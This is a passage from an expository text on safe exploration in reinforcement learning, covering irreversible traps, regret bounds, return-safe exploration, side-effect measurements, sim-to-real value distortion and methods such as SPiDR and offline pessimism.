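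Researchers measure this kind of loss as regret, the reward an agent forgoes compared with the best policy. Over $T$ steps, the best policy earns about $T$ in either world. Any series of choices can earn reward in only one of them, so the robot's expected totals for the two worlds add up to at most $T$. Its regret is therefore at least $T/2$ in at least one world. Theorists usually say that an agent has learned an environment when its average regret per step shrinks towards zero. In that world, the robot's average regret stays at a half or more, however long it runs.

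*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes an environment in which one action leads to heaven and the other to hell, and credits it to Marcus Hutter (2005). Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, uses a similar pair of worlds and defines a trap as a state that, once reached, makes regret grow in proportion to time. Kosoy has in mind spaceships, surgery and rescue work, where a fatal mistake in training is unacceptable and a simulation leaves out too much of the physical world.

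A label on the button, a wiring diagram or a person who has used the machine before could tell the agent whether the button is safe to press. Without prior knowledge, a model or a helper, as Roderick and colleagues note, nobody can guarantee the safety of even the first step. Kosoy doesn't think prior knowledge is a lot to ask for tasks that people can already do, because the knowledge exists. But much of it is intuitive and hard to write down, which makes it difficult to get into the machine. The helper could be a mentor, though Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that in general an algorithm must either ask constantly or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, unless the mentor's way of acting is simple enough to learn.

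This is a worst-case argument, and real buttons are rarely that dangerous. If 999 buttons in 1,000 are harmless, a robot that presses one will probably be fine. The argument rules out a guarantee of safety, but the odds may still be good. Designers would have to know those odds to rely on them, though, and they turn to side-effect methods when they can't say what might go wrong.

### Why standard learning guarantees do not help

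Many theorems in reinforcement learning guarantee that an agent will learn to act well, but most of them either assume that there are no traps or give little weight to the loss when an agent enters one.

Theorists usually exclude traps by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other. They call such an environment communicating or, in much of the work on safe exploration, ergodic. Some well-known algorithms with regret guarantees need this assumption because they depend on the environment's diameter, which is the number of steps on the shortest route between the two states that are furthest apart. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) describes the need for a finite diameter as one of the main limitations of these algorithms. A single staircase makes the diameter infinite if the agent cannot get from the bottom of the cellar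 stairs back to the hallway.

Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) remark in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* that theoretical results usually assume ergodicity and that the agent visits every state infinitely often, which is true of only the simplest applications. Their own theorem covers a far wider class of environments, but to show that average regret shrinks to zero, they still had to assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes. They call that assumption unavoidable, and the example of the two buttons shows why.

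Other results assume that the agent starts afresh after every episode, as it does in a computer game. After a robot falls down the stairs, somebody has to carry it back up and pay for the repairs before it can start again.

A third group of theorems allows traps but judges the agent only relative to its current state. One popular criterion counts the steps on which the agent's policy is clearly worse than the best policy *for that state*, and requires the count to stay reasonably small. For a wrecked robot, every policy is worth the same, so whatever it does is optimal. Going through the cellar door therefore counts as one error, even if the robot spends the next million steps on the cellar floor. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) criticizes several definitions of regret for the same flaw, since they count an agent that has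 landed in hell as a success.

All these definitions measure loss by the agent's own reward, so they can miss harmful side effects. *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators* (Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2021) gives the example of a crop-spraying drone. If the drone damages itself so that it can't spray, its reward falls, and in principle it can detect the loss. If it sprays a passer-by with a harmful chemical, the harm can't be undone either, but its reward may not change. In terms of the task, only the first is a trap. Even a theorem guaranteeing that an agent avoids every trap would not protect the passer-by unless the reward function included people's safety.

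### Exploring only where the agent can return

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, dropped the assumption that an agent can leave every state and required the agent to preserve its ability to return. They illustrate this informally with a skier who won't go down into a valley that has no lift.

The agent starts from a home state $s_0$ and holds a belief $\beta$, a probability distribution over the ways its world might work. At some random time $T$, somebody recalls it. An exploration policy is $\delta$-safe if there is a return policy such that

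$$\mathbb{E}_{\beta}\left[\Pr(\text{the agent gets back to } s_0 \text{ from } s_T)\right] \ge \delta$$

where $s_T$ is the state in which the recall finds the agent. The agent then picks the most informative policy that meets this condition. Setting $\delta$ to 1 is usually too strict, since almost any physical system has some tiny chance of breaking.

A single return policy has to work in every world the agent considers possible. Moldovan and Abbeel show why with a small example related to the two-button problem. Two worlds are equally likely, and the way home from state B is different in each. Because the agent doesn't know which world it is in, going to B is unsafe, even though a way home certainly exists. They also show that planning with the average of the possible worlds fails, because a policy can be safe in the average world and still be unsafe under the agent's actual belief.

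Deciding whether a $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large problem. The algorithm therefore enforces a stricter condition that is easier to compute. It plans in the average world but subtracts a penalty for every transition the agent is unsure about. Any policy that meets this condition is $\delta$-safe under the belief, but some safe policies don't meet it. In one grid example, this method overestimated the chance of failure by a factor of two.

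They tested the method on a simulated Mars rover, using real elevation data for an area 2 km by 1 km. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so any deep crater was a trap. After 15,000 steps, they measured how much uncertainty about the terrain it had removed:

| Required probability of return | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy) |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
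| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The unrestricted explorer learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. Among the three cautious settings, more caution meant slower learning. But where traps are common, an agent with no caution may lose most of its chances to learn.

The guarantee depends on how accurate the agent's belief about its environment is. The rover was given a satellite map and its own climbing limits, and it could measure the ground ahead before driving onto it. A household robot whose belief gave the cellar stairs no chance of being dangerous would pass the safety test and still fall down them. The condition also covers only what the state describes. In the Mars simulation the state was the rover's position, so a rover that came back with a smashed instrument would count as safe. Planning took about 6 seconds per step at the 0.98 setting, compared with 1.6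 for the unrestricted explorer. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) later obtained similar guarantees with less computation, and other methods for limiting real-world exploration have followed.

### Why an agent that tries everything comes to grief

Moldovan and Abbeel's rover never explores some places, and one of them might be the best on the map. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) examines what happens to an agent that explores enough to avoid missing such places.

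Their agent is asymptotically optimal, which means that in every environment a computer could in principle simulate, the value of its policy converges with probability 1 to the best value available from its current position. This standard is weak because it sets no deadline and doesn't count what the agent has already lost. Agents with low regret in trap-free worlds were already well known to fall into traps when there are any, but one might have hoped that this weaker standard would allow an agent to be cautious.

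The theorem also needs what Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven Assumption. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and nothing the agent can do in its true environment leads to nearly maximal rewards for ever. Under this assumption, any event you care to name will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible to the agent. If the event is the agent's destruction, then the agent either gets destroyed or loses the ability to bring its destruction about. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent in the real world that could no longer find any way to destroy itself would have lost a great deal of ordinary capability. (They mention that mental hospitals treat even pens as dangerous.)

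To sketch the proof, suppose the agent jumps off a roof 1,000 times, survives, and never jumps again. Consider a second environment that behaves exactly like the true one, except that the 1,001st jump brings maximal reward forever. Nothing the agent has seen distinguishes the two. If it never makes that jump, it is far from optimal in the second environment, which its guarantee was also supposed to cover. The same reasoning applies after any number of jumps, so the agent must keep jumping forever. More generally, it must keep trying every computable plan in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring. If one of those plans destroys it with probability at least $\varepsilon$ each time, its chance of surviving $k$ attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^k$, which goes to zero as $k$ grows.

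One of the three had run into the problem as a child, when he wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and didn't try, but it bothered him that he could never find out and might be missing out.

The theorem is weak as a forecast about actual robots. The environment with the magic 1,001st jump is absurd, and a critic could fairly say that no engineer needs a robot to be optimal there. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent with a narrower set of hypotheses. It also sets no time limit, so destruction could take a million years, and an event can become inaccessible for odd reasons that nobody would describe as incapacitation. The theorem is much stronger as an argument against demanding eventual optimality in every possible world, because designers can't demand that and also expect the agent to survive. Cohen and colleagues conclude that research on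 safe exploration needs a different target.

An agent can decide that further exploration is not worth it. In one of their examples, a safe action gives a reward of 0.5 per step. A second action gives nothing until some unknown date and 1 per step afterwards, but there is an even chance that the date never comes. An agent that weighs these possibilities correctly tries the second action early on. If it tries again at step 100 and still gets nothing, the probability that the action will ever give a reward has dropped to about 1%. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.46, compared with a certain 0.5. The agent therefore stops exploring for good, even though it may be missing a much larger total reward. Whether it stops before it tries something dangerous depends on what it believed at the start, so it still needs prior knowledge.

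They also ran approximations of three asymptotically optimal agents in a 10-by-10 grid. Each cell had a 20% chance of holding a trap that took away 30 points per step forever. All three agents explored until they fell into traps, and they scored lower than a fourth agent that left exploration to a mentor who knew where the traps were.

### Side effects as training proceeds

These results concern permanent loss to the agent. Burden and colleagues measured damage to the agent's surroundings in their SafeLife study. They trained agents on the game's building task, without a side-effect penalty, and tested them after 5, 10 and 30 million steps. The agents used either PPO or a deep Q-network (DQN), which is Q-learning with a neural network. Each agent played 13,000 test episodes. A side-effect score of 0 means the agent left the green patterns alone, and 1 means it destroyed them all.

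| Agent | Training steps | Levels passed | Average reward (share of maximum) | Side-effect score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | 10% | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| DQN | 5 million | 4% | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| DQN | 10 million | 10% | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| DQN | 30 million | 30% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| PPO | 5 million | 68% | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| PPO | 10 million | 68% | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| PPO | 30 million | 71% | 0.70 | 0.24 |

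The random agent did two to three times as much damage as any trained one. This is a problem for real-world warm-ups, because many warm-ups, including AUP's in SafeLife, begin with random actions. After the first 5 million steps, more training made the agents better at the task but not reliably safer. Reward rose at every stage for both algorithms, while the side-effect score fluctuated between 0.23 and 0.32, as one would expect when the reward function doesn't account for the green patterns.

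The agent with the lowest score was the DQN with the least training, which passed fewer levels than the random agent. It covered only about 7% of the board, compared with 35% for the random agent, so it seems to have done little harm mainly because it moved around so little. For PPO, side effects were low in episodes where the agent earned almost none or almost all of the reward, and highest in between. Burden and colleagues suggest that the agent was only partly competent in these middling episodes. If they are right, a robot halfway through its warm-up may need closer watching than one that has barely begun to learn.

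The scores varied widely between episodes, and they measure each agent's behavior in tests at three points in its training. Nobody totaled the damage done during training, although that figure would be the most useful one for planning a warm-up.

### The case for learning in the real world

Despite these dangers, the real world is the only source of data without modelling error. In a simulation, a dropped vase breaks only if a programmer thought to include that. Plaut and colleagues, like Schimpf and Fluri, expect that an agent trained only in a laboratory will still meet situations it was not prepared for.

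Many mistakes also do little harm. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) distinguishes changes that cannot be undone from changes whose harm cannot be repaired. Cream cannot be taken back out of coffee, but most people who add it are happy with the result. A dropped glass is a real loss if the only way to repair it is with glue. Most of a cleaning robot's mistakes, such as missing a crumb or taking a longer route, waste only a minute. Cohen and colleagues compare this with childhood, when parents try to arrange a world in which a child may break an arm but not her neck, until she knows enough to judge which unknown things are too dangerous to investigate.

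In *REVERSAL-BENCH*, Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) measured how much a robot's surroundings affect whether its mistakes are permanent. In one of their simulations, a robot arm learned to move objects around a table, and nobody put back anything that fell off. As they moved the targets closer to the edge, the share of test runs that ended with the object out of reach rose from 10% to 95%. They then added a shelf just below the edge, within the arm's reach. Objects left the table as often as before, but no run ended in permanent failure. This result is almost true by definition, since the arm can always retrieve an object from the shelf. The comparison is still useful because it shows that the same rate of mistakes can lead to very different rates of permanent failure, depending on the surroundings.

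In another of their tasks, a simulated vehicle had to get past a region that pulled it in with more force than its motor could overcome. One algorithm, which planned with a learned model, eventually found that the vehicle could cross safely at high speed. Under its finished policy the vehicle never got caught, but during exploration it got caught more and more often as the region grew. Someone who saw only the finished policy would not know about these failures. Getting caught did no harm in the simulator, because the researchers could start another run.

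A designer training a real robot could therefore look for a physical equivalent of the shelf, such as a padded floor, plastic cups or a gate across the cellar stairs. Someone still has to think of the hazard first, as with a hard-coded safety rule. The protection also changes what the agent learns. If a shelf catches every cup, pushing one off the table hardly affects what the robot can do later, so an AUP agent would correctly learn a small penalty for it. That penalty would be too small at a table without a shelf.

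## Learning in simulation and carrying the lessons over

The simulation gap, which roboticists also call the sim-to-real gap or the reality gap, is the difference between how a development environment behaves and how the real world behaves. A simulator differs from the real world in many ways, and its designers know about only some of them. The gap matters to side-effect methods because it distorts the value estimates that the agent learns during its warm-up.

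### How a simulator distorts value estimates

In the vase example, leaving the vase alone is worth 10 and breaking it is worth 0. Suppose the simulated floor is too soft, so a dropped vase survives four times out of five. The agent then learns that dropping the vase is worth 8, which makes the penalty 2 instead of 10. Errors in the dynamics, such as the wrong friction, weight or motor delay, usually make an estimate too high or too low but still meaningful. Engineers can also measure many of these quantities on the real machine and correct them in the simulation.

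The designers of a simulation can't measure an object they forgot to include. If the simulated house has no toddler in it, the agent learns that driving across the rug is as harmless as driving across bare floor, and nothing in its training data contradicts this. When the agent meets a toddler after training, its neural network still produces a value for the image, even though it is unlike any in training, and that value may be the one it learned for a cushion.

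A simulator can also contain the right objects in too few arrangements. If every vase in training stood on a table, a network can get all its training values right by treating tables as fragile. It may then give the wrong value to a vase on the floor, a mistake that can't be detected from its training results.

Most simulated runs also stop at some point, and whatever would have happened next is missing from the estimates. AUP's first gridworlds stopped after 20 steps at most. Suppose a robot leaves a tap running, the room floods 30 steps later, and an auxiliary reward pays 1 point per step while the floor is dry. With a discount factor of 0.996, the flood costs about 222 of the 250 points the agent could have earned. In runs of 20 steps, leaving the tap on earns exactly as much as turning it off, so the penalty is 0. Some algorithms extrapolate past a time limit instead of treating it as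 the end of everything, but an agent that has only ever seen dry floors will extrapolate more dry floors. (All of this assumes that the agent acts the same way in both places, which an agent able to recognise a test may not do.)

Simulators are most likely to leave out rare dangers. Engineers build a simulator from what they know and tune it to recordings of the real machine. If a danger turns up once in 100,000 steps, a recording of 50,000 steps has a 61% chance of containing no example of it, and adding it to the simulator would hardly improve the match with the recording. Many dangers also involve collisions, spills or breakages, which are hard to compute. *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives contact between objects as an example of what simulators commonly fail to model.

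A danger that is rare overall can still be certain in a particular situation. Toddlers may lie on the rug for only a few minutes a year, but a robot that drives across it in those minutes will hit one. A simulator without toddlers is still almost perfectly accurate on average over the year.

Training can also teach an agent to exploit the simulator's mistakes. The agent learns to take the actions that earn the most reward, and an action can earn a high reward because it is good or because the simulator is wrong about it. In *Protective Policy Transfer*, Yu, Liu and Turk (2020) gave their simulated four-legged robot no extra reward for exceeding a set speed, to keep it from exploiting unrealistic movements.

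### The simulation bound

A simulator that is nearly right at every step can still give badly wrong values, because the errors accumulate. The standard result on this accumulation is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002 in their work on exploration. It compares the value of one policy in two worlds that have the same states, actions and rewards but slightly different transition probabilities.

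Let $P$ be the real transition probabilities under the policy and $\hat{P}$ the simulated ones. The total variation distance at a state is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $\hat{P}$ give to the same set of next states, and $e$ is the largest such distance over all states. If the robot slips on 3% of its steps on a wet floor and the simulated robot slips on 2%, the distance there is 0.01.

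Write $V$ for the policy's real value and $\hat{V}$ for its simulated value. The immediate rewards cancel, and the difference splits into two sums:

$$V(s) - \hat{V}(s) = \gamma \sum_{s'} \left[ P(s' \mid s) - \hat{P}(s' \mid s) \right] V(s') + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat{P}(s' \mid s) \left[ V(s') - \hat{V}(s') \right]$$

The left-hand sum is the effect of one wrong step. With rewards between 0 and 1, every value lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, so moving a probability of $e$ to the wrong states changes this sum by at most $e/(1-\gamma)$. The right-hand sum is the error inherited from later states, which is at most $\Delta$, the largest error in any state. Therefore

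$$\Delta \le \frac{\gamma e}{1-\gamma} + \gamma \Delta, \qquad \text{and so} \qquad \Delta \le \frac{\gamma e}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that this is too pessimistic when the discount factor is high. The derivation lets the simulator misplace another 1% of the probability at every step, even after the total has passed 100%. They instead track how much probability the two worlds still have in common after $t$ steps, which is at least $(1-e)^t$. When the rewards are the same in both worlds, this gives

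$$\Delta \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-e)}$$

For a transition error of 0.01, the two bounds are:

| Discount factor | Largest possible value | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.996 | 250 | 622 | 178 |

At a discount factor of 0.9, the simulated value is off by at most 9% of the full range. At 0.99, the lemma's bound covers almost the whole range, so it gives almost no information. The last row is the setting that worked best for AUP in the box world, where the lemma allows an error larger than any possible value.

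Lobel and Parr's bound can't be improved, because they found two worlds in which a policy's value differs by exactly that much. In one, the policy earns 1 point per step forever. In the other, it also has a 1% chance at each step of falling into a trap, a state that gives no reward and has no exit. At a discount factor of 0.99, the policy's value is 100 without the trap and 50.3 with it. So for a given size of transition error, leaving a trap out of a simulator can distort a policy's value as much as any omission can.

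An agent needs a high discount factor to take account of long-term side effects such as the flood, because with a low one it almost ignores slow consequences. A designer who chooses a low discount factor can trust the values from a fairly good simulator, but a factor high enough to make slow damage count requires an extremely accurate simulator. Guaranteeing values within 1 point of 100 at a discount factor of 0.99 requires a transition error of no more than about 1 in 10,000.

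This is a worst case, and many transition errors are harmless. Total variation can also exaggerate small errors in physical machines. If a simulator predicts that a robot will stop at exactly 2 metres and it stops at 2.001 metres, the predicted and actual outcomes don't overlap, so the distance is 1, the largest possible. Robots trained in such simulators often work anyway, because a millimetre rarely matters, though it does at the edge of a table.

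### Agents that had met the danger before

*Generalizing from a Few Environments in Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019), from OATML, isolates the problem of learning from too few situations. Its agent moved through five-by-five grids, each with some walls, one lava cell and one goal. Only the layout differed from grid to grid. The agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 point for entering the lava, and the run ended when it did either or after 50 steps. In an easier setting it saw the whole map, while in a harder one it uncovered the map as it moved, through a three-by-three window.

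DQN agents trained for a million episodes on between 1 and 1,000 layouts, then had a single attempt at each of a set of new layouts, with no further learning. Running out of time counted as an acceptable failure and touching the lava as a catastrophe. Even agents trained on 1,000 layouts sometimes touched the lava. The catastrophe rates appear only as curves, but the axis for the harder setting is marked from 0 to 9%, so most attempts did not end in catastrophe. Agents that could see the whole map reached the goal more often, but the catastrophe rates were similar in both settings.

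Two remedies reduced catastrophes without eliminating them. The simpler one was an ensemble of nine networks, trained separately from different random starting weights. The agent acted on the average of their estimates. In one test layout, one network rated a step into the lava as the best move, but a different move had the highest average. The other remedy was a blocker, a separate network trained on the agent's training history to predict which actions end in catastrophe. If the blocker predicted a more than 50% chance that the agent's preferred action would be catastrophic, it rejected that action and checked the next best. With more than 100 training layouts, the agent with a blocker reached the goal less often than the plain agent, possibly because the blocker rejected too many safe moves.

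The ensemble helped much less in CoinRun, a platform game where a character runs and jumps over hazards. A jump into lava can take about five steps, and the agent cannot change course in mid-air. OATML found that averaging five agents did not significantly reduce catastrophes. They suspect that the ensemble follows different agents at successive steps, so the character has no consistent plan.

When the five agents had trained on only 10 levels, the differences between their estimates still helped to predict a catastrophe one step ahead, in time to call a human. The differences helped less for predicting a catastrophe within the next 10 steps, or after training on 200 levels.

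These 2019 networks had three layers, and larger ones may well generalise better. Kenton and colleagues cite an earlier study in which agents generalised perfectly after training on 10,000 similar grids, although it did not measure safety. But a larger network would not fix the blocker's main weakness. Its training labels mark the last action before a catastrophe, so it cannot detect an action that makes a catastrophe inevitable many steps later. Many side effects are delayed in this way. Training on more environments does not help every method either, since AUP's side effects tended to increase with the number of training levels.

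### Training across many simulators

Domain randomisation is the usual remedy for wrong dynamics in a simulator. The designers choose a range for each physical quantity they are unsure about, create many copies of the simulator with values drawn from those ranges, and train one policy on all of them. For a four-legged robot, Yu and colleagues varied the friction between 0.4 and 1.5, the robot's mass between 60% and 150% of its normal value, and the strength of its motors. A policy that walks well in all these versions will probably walk in the real world if the real values fall within the ranges.

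Domain randomisation can cause problems when safety is a strict limit. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) studies tasks where the agent must maximise its reward while keeping a separate total expected cost within a budget. Domain randomisation applies that budget to the average over all the simulators. With a budget of 1, a policy that has a cost of 0 in nine simulators and 10 in the tenth passes, because its average cost is 1, even though the real world might resemble the tenth.

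Making all the simulators alike doesn't solve this. In a small example from As and colleagues, an agent chooses once between two actions, and the state that gives a reward also carries a cost. With their error parameter set to 0.1, one action leads to that state 60% of the time in every simulator and 70% of the time in reality. The budget allows the agent to reach it 60% of the time. The agent takes this action because it brings more reward, which uses the whole budget in simulation and exceeds it in reality. However small the error, the agent still exceeds the budget, though by less as the error shrinks.

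Training on a wider range of simulator settings may not help if the simulators lack a mechanism. As and colleagues trained a virtual race car on a simple steering model and tested it on a more realistic one with tyre forces and detailed motor behaviour. The car still broke its safety limit in the test after they widened the range of a throttle setting from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9.

### Adding a cost where the simulators differ

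SPiDR, short for "Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization", adds a safety margin that depends on the situation. While the agent acts in one simulator, several others with different settings each predict the next state from the same state and action. The algorithm computes the variance of their predictions for every component of the state (each position, angle and speed) and adds up these variances. It then multiplies the sum by a weight $\lambda$ and adds it to the ordinary cost:

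$$\tilde{c}(s,a) = c(s,a) + \lambda \sum_{j} \text{Var}\left( s'_{1,j}, \dots, s'_{n,j} \right)$$

Here $s'_{i,j}$ is component $j$ of the state that simulator $i$ predicts. If a robot brakes gently and three simulators predict that it will stop at 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 metres, the variance is about 0.007. If it brakes from high speed and the predictions are 1, 2 and 3 metres, the variance is about 0.67, a hundred times larger. The agent then trains as usual, but it has to fit this enlarged cost into the same budget, so it avoids actions whose results are hard to predict.

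The method rests on a relative of the simulation bound. For a policy $\pi$,

$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi) \le C_{\text{sim}}(\pi) + \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}\left[ D(s,a) \right]$$

where $C_{\text{sim}}$ is the average cost over the simulators. $D$ is the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real outcomes, which measures how far one would have to move the probability to turn one distribution into the other. A stopping point that is off by a millimetre now counts as a millimetre. $L$ limits how quickly the future cost can change as the state changes, and near the edge of a table it could be enormous. If the added cost is always at least as large as the last term, a policy that keeps within the budget in simulation also keeps within it in the real world.

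Calculating $L$ or $D$ requires real-world data, so SPiDR uses the variance as a substitute. As and colleagues trained policies only in simulation, then tested them on a remote-controlled race car and a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot the size of a dog. For the Go1, the cost was the number of time steps on which any joint came too close to the end of its range. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation stayed within the cost limit in simulation but far exceeded it on both machines, while those trained with SPiDR stayed within it on both. The car also earned more reward with SPiDR than with domain randomisation, because it drove more slowly and stopped overshooting its target.

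The SPiDR policies on the Go1 completed all their trials without falling. RAMU, an earlier method that trains in a single simulator and estimates values pessimistically, followed its commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest. The comparison is a little unfair to RAMU because As and colleagues ran it without domain randomisation, in keeping with its original design. On six simulated tasks with a deliberate mismatch between training and testing, SPiDR met the limit every time, while plain domain randomisation never did. An ensemble of eight simulators was enough in the tasks where As and colleagues varied the number.

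Setting a stricter budget in simulation is simpler, but it was not enough for the race car. Even with a budget of zero, the car broke the limit on the real track, partly because the training algorithm could not find a policy with zero cost.

Choosing $\lambda$ involves trials on the real robot. As and colleagues recommend starting with a large value and lowering it, trial by trial, until the real cost comes close to the budget. The first trial is safe only if the starting value is large enough, so the designers need some idea of how accurate their simulator is to choose that value.

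### Dangers missing from every simulator

SPiDR's added cost doesn't require a list of dangers, which makes it attractive for avoiding side effects. But it depends entirely on differences between simulators. If vases never break in any of them, every simulator predicts that a dropped vase will land intact, so the variance does not reflect the danger. More simulators would not help, because they would all have the same omission. A designer could randomise whether vases break, but would first have to think of that danger.

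The assumptions behind the guarantee rule this case out. To show that the variance is a good enough substitute, As and colleagues assume that the real world is close to the average of the simulators. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which becomes infinite if something that can happen in the real world, such as a vase breaking, has zero probability in every simulator. They also assume that the simulators' predictions always have some minimum spread, since otherwise the variance could be close to zero where the real error is large.

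The virtual race car seems to be a counterexample. None of its training simulators modelled tyre forces, yet SPiDR was the only method that kept it within its limit. This is probably because the simulators' predictions differed most in the same situations where the missing tyre forces were dangerous. At high speed, a small change in the throttle setting makes a large difference to where the car ends up, and tyre forces also matter most. In another test, in which a cart balances a pole, the predictions differed more as the cart pushed harder, and most when the pole was nearly upright and could fall either way.

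A penalty on unpredictability makes a robot gentler, which protects it against many dangers that no one modelled. The penalty does not help when the harmful action is slow and predictable. For example, if vases don't break in the simulators, a robot that carefully slides one off a table receives almost no extra penalty.

Ensembles of networks have a similar weakness. The nine networks in the lava grids started from different weights but trained on the same layouts, so their estimates could all contain the same mistake. Kaushik, Arndt and Kyrki (2022) state the corresponding assumption in the problem statement of *SafeAPT*. Their robot does not know the real friction or mass, but it knows a set of possible values that includes the real ones. They train a large collection of policies in simulation and score each by its worst safety result over a sample of those values. The real robot then tries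 only policies whose estimated safety, minus a margin for uncertainty, is above a limit, and it updates the estimates after every trial. The updates correct for differences in safety between simulation and reality, but the robot has to carry out a policy to discover that the policy's score was wrong.

### Transferring something easier than the task

A policy that performs a task well may depend on details that the simulator gets wrong, though some simpler skills depend on them less. Yu and colleagues trained two policies in simulation, one to walk and one only to keep the robot from falling. They expected the protective policy to transfer better, because standing upright is usually less sensitive to friction and weight than walking fast.

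A third network estimates how safe the robot would be if it took one step with the walking policy and then switched to the protective one. In the new environment, the robot starts with only the protective policy and gives the walking policy a little more control in each trial until the robot falls. It then adjusts a second threshold, for switching back to walking, until it falls again. The search therefore involves at most two unsafe trials. The new environments were also simulated. Two falls are acceptable only if neither causes permanent damage.

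Wagenmaker and colleagues transfer policies for exploring. An agent needs precise movements to push a puck to an exact spot, but not to make contact with the puck and learn how it slides. Their theoretical example resembles a combination lock. With 20 steps and two actions, the agent must choose the same action 19 times in a row to find out which policy is best, and random choices succeed in about 1 run in 524,000. The best policy in the simulator always chooses the other action, so transferring it hardly helps. But the simulator and the real world behave identically until the last step, so an agent that has learned in simulation how to reach every state can go straight to the state where they differ.

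The algorithm first trains a set of policies that together reach every part of the simulator. In the real world, the agent follows one of them up to some step and then acts at random until the episode ends. It fits value estimates to the data, derives a new policy from them, and keeps either that policy or the simulator's task policy, whichever performs better in real trials. The theorem says that this finds a policy as close to the best as one likes, in a number of real episodes that grows polynomially with the length of the task, provided that

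$$e \le \frac{\lambda^*}{64\, d H A^3}$$

$H$ is the number of steps, $A$ the number of actions, and $d$ the number of features needed to describe the transitions. $\lambda^*$ measures how easily the agent can reach every part of the simulator and is at most $1/d$. The theorem also assumes that the simulator and the real world both have a simple mathematical structure, and that the agent's function class can represent the values it needs.

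The condition is very strict. With 10 features, 20 steps and 4 actions, the transition error can be at most about 1 in 8 million. A version of the simulation lemma in the same paper shows that, with an error that small, an agent could transfer its task policy directly and lose at most $2H^2e$, where $H$ is the number of steps and $e$ is the transition error. That is about 0.0001 of a possible 20 points. The theorem is an advance for anyone who needs to get closer to the optimum than this, but it does not explain why the method works with an ordinary, inaccurate simulator.

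Experiments by Wagenmaker and colleagues suggest that exploration policies trained in simulation can help a real robot learn a task. The team trained 15 such policies for 20 million steps in a simulator with varied friction, then used them on a real Franka robot arm that had to push a puck to the edge of a table. The policy trained in the simulator to do the task itself failed on the real arm, even with domain randomisation, and still failed in all six runs when it continued learning from its own real attempts. With data from the exploration policies, the arm learned the task in all six runs. In a simulated test with a different arm, which had to touch a hanging ball with chopsticks, the transferred task policy never touched the ball, so it had no successes to learn from.

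Side-effect methods might benefit from this approach, because they need accurate values in many states, not just along the best route. But the method has no safety constraint, and it needs random actions. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that an agent that only follows policies covering everything in the simulator can still miss what matters in the real world, however long it follows them. The lack of a safety constraint is harmless when the robot is moving a puck on a table, but in a house, a policy trained to reach every part of the simulator would eventually take the robot through the cellar door. SPiDR keeps a robot away from situations where its simulators' predictions differ, so the robot never collects the data that would correct them. An exploration policy can collect that data and can even discover a danger that every simulator left out, but the robot has to encounter the danger to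 discover it.

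## Learning about danger without causing it

An agent doesn't have to meet a danger itself if a person has already met it or can recognise it in time. People can pass on what they know by sharing records of their own actions, judging behaviour the agent has only imagined, blocking its dangerous actions, or acting in its place.

### Learning values from records

Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent entirely on recorded experience. For example, a person could steer a cleaning robot by remote control for a year while the robot logs every state, action, reward and next state. Q-learning can replay these logs repeatedly and apply its usual update to each step. In principle, the logs could also train AUP's auxiliary values and replace the random episodes at the start of its warm-up.

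The trouble comes from the maximum in the update, because the highest-rated action in the next state may be one that nobody ever took there. A neural network still produces an estimate for it, and some of these estimates will be too high. Suppose every state offers ten actions, each truly worth 10 points, and the estimates have random errors of about 1 point. The algorithm always uses the highest of the ten estimates, which will be about 1.5 points too high on average. The error in each state's estimate also carries over to the state before it, so at a discount factor of 0.9 the estimates settle about 14 points too high. An agent learning live would try the overrated action and lower its estimate when it earned less than expected, but an agent learning from logs can't try the action to correct the error.

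The usual remedy is pessimism, which means lowering an estimate when little data supports it. In a small world, the agent can subtract an amount that depends on $n(s,a)$, the number of times action $a$ appears in state $s$ in the logs:

$$Q_{\text{low}}(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \frac{k}{\sqrt{n(s,a)}}$$

With the caution setting $k$ at 10, an action with an estimate of 8 and 100 examples scores 7, while one with an estimate of 12 and one example scores 2. An action with no examples gets the lowest possible value. In larger worlds the same state rarely occurs twice, so designers use the disagreement between several networks instead of a count, or train the network to give low values to actions missing from the logs. The agent then stays close to what the person did, but it can still do better than the person by combining the best parts of different runs.

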